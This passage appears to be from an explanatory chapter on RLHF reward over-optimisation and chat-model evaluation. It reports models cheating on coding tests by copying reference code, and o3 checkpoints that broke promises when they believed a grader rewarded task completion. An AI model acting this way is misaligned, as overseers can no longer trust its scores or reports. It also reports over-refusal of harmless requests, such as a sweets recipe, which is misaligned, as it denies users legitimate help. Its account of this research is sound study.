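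In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed a far larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain, and it also moved much further before quality fell. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, with a divergence that grows roughly with $\ln n$. Each RL update starts from the previous one, so without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement probably has no effect on quality. A developer therefore can't take a safe KL limit from a best-of-n experiment and apply it to PPO. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached the higher peak.

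For true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, the reward model's errors must grow as replies move away from its training data. If longer replies were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may go on favouring length well past the point where it helps. Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, however high the score goes.

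### Does the KL penalty prevent it?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty values. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings.

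Touvron and colleagues view the KL penalty more favourably, writing that it made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, by which they mean high scores from the reward model but low scores from people. They cite similar findings from OpenAI's work on summarisation and InstructGPT, but report no run without a penalty.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model and PPO, a KL coefficient of 0.2 stopped over-optimisation, but the final policy was considerably worse than the best they obtained with several reward models and weaker penalties.

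These findings are compatible. A policy held close to its reference can't produce the strange replies that a reward model overrates most, so a penalty reduces hacking. On Gao and colleagues' evidence, stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have worked equally well. The penalty is still convenient because it restrains the policy between evaluations. However, the developer has to choose beta before knowing where quality will peak.

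### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty might give no protection against some kinds of reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and studies errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Extreme errors are rare under such a distribution, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases.

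Suppose the chance that a reply from the reference policy has an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new policy that writes such replies with probability $10/t$, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about

$$\frac{10}{t} \ln \frac{10/t}{1/t^2} = \frac{10}{t}\ln(10t),$$

which is 0.09 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0002 nats for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy earns a huge reward almost free of penalty by very occasionally writing an absurdly overrated reply, and its true quality doesn't improve. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same gain would cost about 10 nats however large $t$ was.

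Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the errors do not seem to be independent in practice. For example, if a reward model overrates long replies and length is related to quality, its errors are not independent of quality.

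They then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but found none worth exploiting. Writing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

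The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful policies with a low KL divergence can exist, but training may never find them. Its assumption didn't seem to hold for these two reward models, although the test measured total scores, which only suggest how the errors behave. The 2022 experiments show the more ordinary risk of quality falling in actual training runs.

### Reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek encountered reward over-optimisation while training R1 against its helpfulness reward model. The reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage. The earlier steps used rule-based rewards, such as rewards for correct answers.

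The model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 before this stage to 2029 in the finished version, so its programming improved despite a short period of preference training. The rule-based rewards probably account for most of the gain, though DeepSeek published no matching run with preference rewards throughout.

The case also differs from Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the proxy had learned to predict the gold score itself. Codeforces measures a different skill, so the fall could mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model, forgetting how to program, or both. This may not matter to the developer, because either would be a reason to stop. The case shows the value of tracking a task that no reward model scores.

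### A second reward model and early stopping

Touvron and colleagues at Meta checked their reward models against a more general one, trained on a variety of open preference datasets. If the policy's score rose on the reward models used in training but fell on the general one, the policy would probably be exploiting errors in the training models. They saw no such divergence and suggested that repeatedly collecting new preferences may have helped to prevent it.

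Checking the policy with a second reward model catches only errors that the two reward models don't share. A second model trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons would probably overrate the same replies. It is better to use a different model family and different annotators for the second model, and never to train the policy on its scores. Even then, both sets of annotators may favour long or confident replies, so people still have to read samples.

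Early stopping requires a few trustworthy measurements at different divergences. Under the RL formula, $R/d = a - b\ln d$, so plotting $R/d$ against $\ln d$ should give a straight line. Suppose human ratings show a gain over the initial policy of 0.72 at 4 nats and 0.89 at 16 nats. Since $d$ is the square root of the divergence, it rises from 2 to 4, and $R/d$ falls from 0.36 to 0.22. The line through these points has $b \approx 0.2$ and $a \approx 0.5$, which puts the peak near 20 nats. Two noisy ratings can't locate the peak precisely, but a developer can use the estimate to choose where to measure next, though a new reward model requires a new estimate.

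### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose the five models score an ordinary good reply at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a strange reply at 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 4.2.

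| Combination | Ordinary reply | Strange reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The mean lets one faulty model decide the result. The other two rules penalise the strange reply because the models disagree about it.

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting the variance of its scores prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A KL coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance.

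This is good evidence that ensembles correct errors that vary from one training run to the next. The gains held at other reward model sizes, including 1.3 billion parameters, close to the policy's 1.4 billion. But five models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same bias, and if all five overrate long replies, their scores won't diverge. The experiment also couldn't detect biases that the gold model shared with real annotators. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, which is minor compared with generation for small reward models but not for five models of 70 billion parameters.

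### Fresh labels

New comparisons from the current policy correct the reward model where the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their RL formula. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(a - b\ln d + b \ln k).$$

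Fresh labels therefore add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$ and $d = 4.48$, four rounds would raise it from 0.90 to 2.14.

They calculated this result but did not test it. It must be wrong for very short rounds, because the formula gives unlimited gains as $k$ grows. New labels reduce the errors that appear as the policy moves away from old data, but not random error that is present from the start or mistakes that annotators make consistently.

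### Reward shaping

Reward shaping transforms the scores before training uses them. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, because no single reply can then earn an enormous score. InternLM2's reward model comes close to having a bounded reward, with a loss term that keeps scores between −5 and 5. Meta's rule for PPO instead used the logit to convert scores between 0 and 1 back to an unbounded scale.

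Applying a logistic function to the raw score also weakens the incentive to increase scores that are already high. Raising the raw score from 0 to 1 raises the shaped reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. However, two good replies then receive almost the same reward, and Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows training.

GRPO limits each reply's advantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of $G$ replies, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 for 16 replies, whatever the raw score. None of these transformations changes which reply scores highest, so a reward model that gives padded answers higher scores will still do so after shaping. Shaping is therefore best combined with better labels or a correction for the particular bias.

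### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO and two related methods showed the same rise and fall in quality as the policy moved away from its reference. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data.

The loss helps to explain this. Suppose 75% of people would prefer reply $c$ to reply $r$. If the data contained all their votes, the loss would be lowest at an implied reward gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a difference of 11 nats between the two log-ratios. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and with a single vote for $c$, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. Only the limits of training then stop the policy from treating a mild preference as a certainty.

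Label smoothing restores a finite optimum to the DPO loss, and stopping training early or collecting preference labels on the new policy's own replies also limits over-optimisation. The DPO loss is no more reliable than PPO's reward curve as a measure of reply quality, so developers need to sample replies from several checkpoints and have an independent judge compare them.

### Exploiting a test

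Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a policy can still exploit a gap in the test. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, or called it when its own code failed.

The developers suggest that this happens when tasks are too hard for the model. If the model fails 15 of 16 attempts without cheating and gets a reward of 1 on the other by cheating, GRPO's normalisation gives the cheating attempt the maximum advantage of 3.87. They switched to the more capable QwQ-32B, but it learned to rewrite only the easy operations and leave the computationally intensive ones to the existing library. They then gave no reward to any response that used the library's operators.

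Models that learn to cheat on their training task can also cheat on other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that cheated to pass visible tests did the same on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less often on LeetCode, probably because its harder problems also made cheating more difficult.

### Reward-seeking

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what will score highly and acts on that reasoning. For example, a model that avoids cheating only because it expects a grader to catch it is seeking reward without hacking it.

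A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise that as a test.

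They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over other authorities also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

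The behaviour of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

These results weaken some of the checks described above. A reward-seeking model could do well with a second reward model, or on a safety benchmark, because it detects a grader, and then behave differently where it detects none. However, the effect did not replicate when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after training on verifiable rewards. That was one person's course project on a single model family, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

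Researchers don't yet know which kinds of training encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied tasks make it more likely, plausibly because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a habit learned for one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to try to change the pressure itself, instead of penalising bad behaviour that a reward-seeking model may learn to hide from the grader.

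## Judging the finished chat model

A developer can judge a finished chat model with the reward models used to train it, an independent language model, or human raters. Meta used all three on Llama 2-Chat. The model's lead over ChatGPT was largest with the reward models, smaller with the independent language model, and smallest with human raters.

### From reward models to human raters

From its third RLHF version onward, Llama 2-Chat scored higher than ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models. Touvron and colleagues based that comparison on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. It favoured Llama 2-Chat because that model was trained to raise these same scores, and because the reward models reflect Meta's guidelines, which ChatGPT was not trained to follow.

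GPT-4, which had no part in the training, gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead, with a win rate just above 60%. But GPT-4's preferences often differed from those of Meta's annotators.

Three people compared the two models' replies to each of about 4,000 prompts. They rated which reply was more helpful, "while also being safe and honest", on a seven-point scale with a tie in the middle. Against ChatGPT, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Leaving out ties, as Meta did in its GPT-4 comparison, gives a win rate of 52.6%. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, the 3.5-point lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the lead, but the way Meta set up the test could.

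### How the set-up affects the result

ChatGPT had no system prompt of its own, so Meta gave it Llama 2-Chat's, which asks for helpful, safe and honest answers. When Touvron and colleagues repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. Meta's main result was therefore the one less favorable to its own model. Removing one paragraph of instructions changed the win rate by 8 percentage points, more than twice the gap between wins and losses in the main evaluation.

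The raters often disagreed. Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the models were closely matched, as with Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT. Using five raters in earlier experiments had made little difference.

The prompts covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that they included no coding or reasoning prompts, although one of their printed examples is a percentage problem about jelly beans. Llama 2 was much weaker at code than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The 70B base model solved 29.9% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The human evaluation therefore supports parity in everyday conversation but provides little evidence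 about programming.

Preference is also a poor measure of accuracy. Llama 2-Chat did better than ChatGPT with raters on factual questions, but in some cases both answers were correct and the raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 64.1% for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

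On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, users rather than the developer choose the prompts, and they vote between two anonymous models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, a week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google Gemini model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Voters may still prefer a confident wrong answer if they can't check it.

### Safety ratings

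Meta also had people rate replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant a safety violation, and 3 meant a safe reply that was unhelpful or had another serious fault. Falcon, another open model, had a similar share of violations to Llama 2-Chat 34B but a much lower average rating (3.88 against 4.45). Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, and many of its replies scored 3. A violation rate on its own favours models that write so little, because short replies are less likely to contain a violation.

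Raters agreed much more about safety than about helpfulness, and their average AC2 on safety was 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. Agreement was lower for models with more violations, so the score may be high partly because many replies were plainly safe. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favoured their own model.

A fixed set of prompts can't measure how hard it is to find new failures, so Meta had more than 350 people attack the models and counted how many prompts that produced a violation each person found per hour. For the 7B model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The time a tester needed to find a violation rose from about half an hour to more than two hours, which is a real improvement but not much of an obstacle to a patient attacker.

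### Adding safety data

Meta also relied on its own reward models to score both safety and helpfulness in its experiment with six copies of the model. Touvron and colleagues found that as they increased the safety data from zero to about 100,000 samples, average helpfulness stayed level and the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared.

Some individual replies became much less helpful. In one example, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, then invited her out for a slice. The copy trained without safety data accepted and joked about pineapple, while the copy trained with all the safety data declined, saying such opinions were inappropriate "in a professional setting". The reward model did penalize the refusal for helpfulness, scoring it 0.04 against 0.84 for the other reply, but the refusal's safety score was higher (0.70 against 0.58).

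### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on two sets of prompts. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% (from one refusal to eight) as safety data increased. On 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, it rose from 15% to 27%. When asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of sweet, the model warned about crack cocaine.

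How often users get false refusals depends on how often they send borderline prompts. If one prompt in 100 is borderline, then at the higher rates the model would wrongly refuse about one prompt in 300, six times the rate on ordinary prompts alone.

Independent researchers found the problem soon after the release. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They labelled every reply themselves. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts that each model refused.

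| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Mistral had low rates of false refusal, but without its safety prompt it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts, and most of its false refusals concerned private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to particular words. After an earlier version of their study and other criticism, Meta dropped Llama 2-Chat's default system prompt. Without it, the model still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

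Newer models soon handled these prompts easily. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, which three other models then checked. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Of this subset, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 96.0%, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%.

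The improvement is probably real, but the size of the drop in refusals is misleading. Choosing prompts that existing models refuse raises those models' refusal rates. Llama 3.1 came out after the first version of the benchmark, so it probably wasn't used to select the prompts. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. They also found that the newer Llama models answered more of the harmful prompts.

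### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (−0.03). The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench prompts, in percent.

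| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.3 | 29.7 |

The choice of models and prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. The earlier study included very cautious closed models and measured false refusals on the hard subset. In the later study, several models almost never gave an unsafe answer, which left little variation in safety to correlate with false refusals. But Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a developer doesn't have to accept many false refusals to get a safe model.

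Averages hide differences between topics here too. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Measured rates of harmful compliance also depend on the judge model. Al Hasan and Biswas found that these rates varied substantially between two judges, while false-refusal rates hardly changed.

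### Open-weight models in 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. According to Reflection, no other open-weight model that balances the two comparably well refuses more harmful requests.

The gap between open and closed models is widest on computer security. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on requests for code that demonstrates or exploits a software flaw. Five of the seven closed models refused every request, including 157 lower-risk ones, and so turned away some legitimate security work. The three open-weight models helped with nearly everything. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never.

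A refusal rate can also change with the wording of the requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused between 0% and 31% of requests depending on the framing, and Mistral Large 3 refused between 0% and 36%.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for typical refusal phrases with a judge's reading of the replies. For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judge 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%.

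Open and closed models are also hard to compare because a closed service can block a request before the model replies. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no such blocking for open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. A table that ranks open and closed models together may therefore compare some models alone with others behind a filter.

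### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 with and without the filter that its own service uses. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the conversation against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the reply.

For its main internal test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o labelled each reply as unsafe, a refusal, or a safe and relevant answer, and agreed with human assessments on more than 95% of a sample. The table gives percentages, with the last column calculated from the other two. The figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies used.

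| System | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |

The filter removed two-thirds of R1's unsafe replies, but it also removed some good ones, lowering the share of safe answers by 5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as safe as the filtered R1 and refused far less often.

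R1 averaged 85.9 on six public safety benchmarks without the filter and 95.0 with it. The whole reported difference comes from HarmBench, where the score rose from 35.0 to 89.3. R1's unfiltered HarmBench score was low partly because the model wrote out copyrighted song lyrics on request, so the internal test is better evidence of how well the filter stops dangerous advice.

DeepSeek concludes in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model alone is moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o, and that the filter raises its safety to a superior level. The internal results support the first claim. The second claim holds for the rate of unsafe replies, but not if refusals count against the system.

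### After the weights are public

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, so the first row of the table describes what they have. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar filter, but it can't make them, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one. A company can correct a fault in its own service for every user at once, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained safety behaviour, so a safety result for an open-weight model applies only to the exact version tested.

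### A checklist for reading a model report

- **Judge:** Find out who or what chose the winner. Scores from the reward models used in training show that training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence that users will prefer the model.
- **Ties:** Look for wins, ties and losses separately. A 36% win rate is a narrow lead if 31.5% of comparisons are ties, and a heavy defeat if there are none.
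- **Prompts:** Compare the test prompts with the intended use. If the report leaves out coding, long conversations or a language you need, test those yourself.
- **System prompts:** Check what instructions each model received, and whether the released model uses the same ones by default.
- **Refusals:** Look for false refusals on both ordinary and borderline prompts, next to the rate of harmful answers from the same version of the model. Check whether a phrase search or a judge counted them.
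- **Breakdown:** Look for results by topic and language, and for single and multi-turn conversations.
- **Filters:** For a model you plan to download, use only the safety figures for the weights alone.
- **Changes:** Repeat the safety and refusal tests after any further fine-tuning or change of system prompt.
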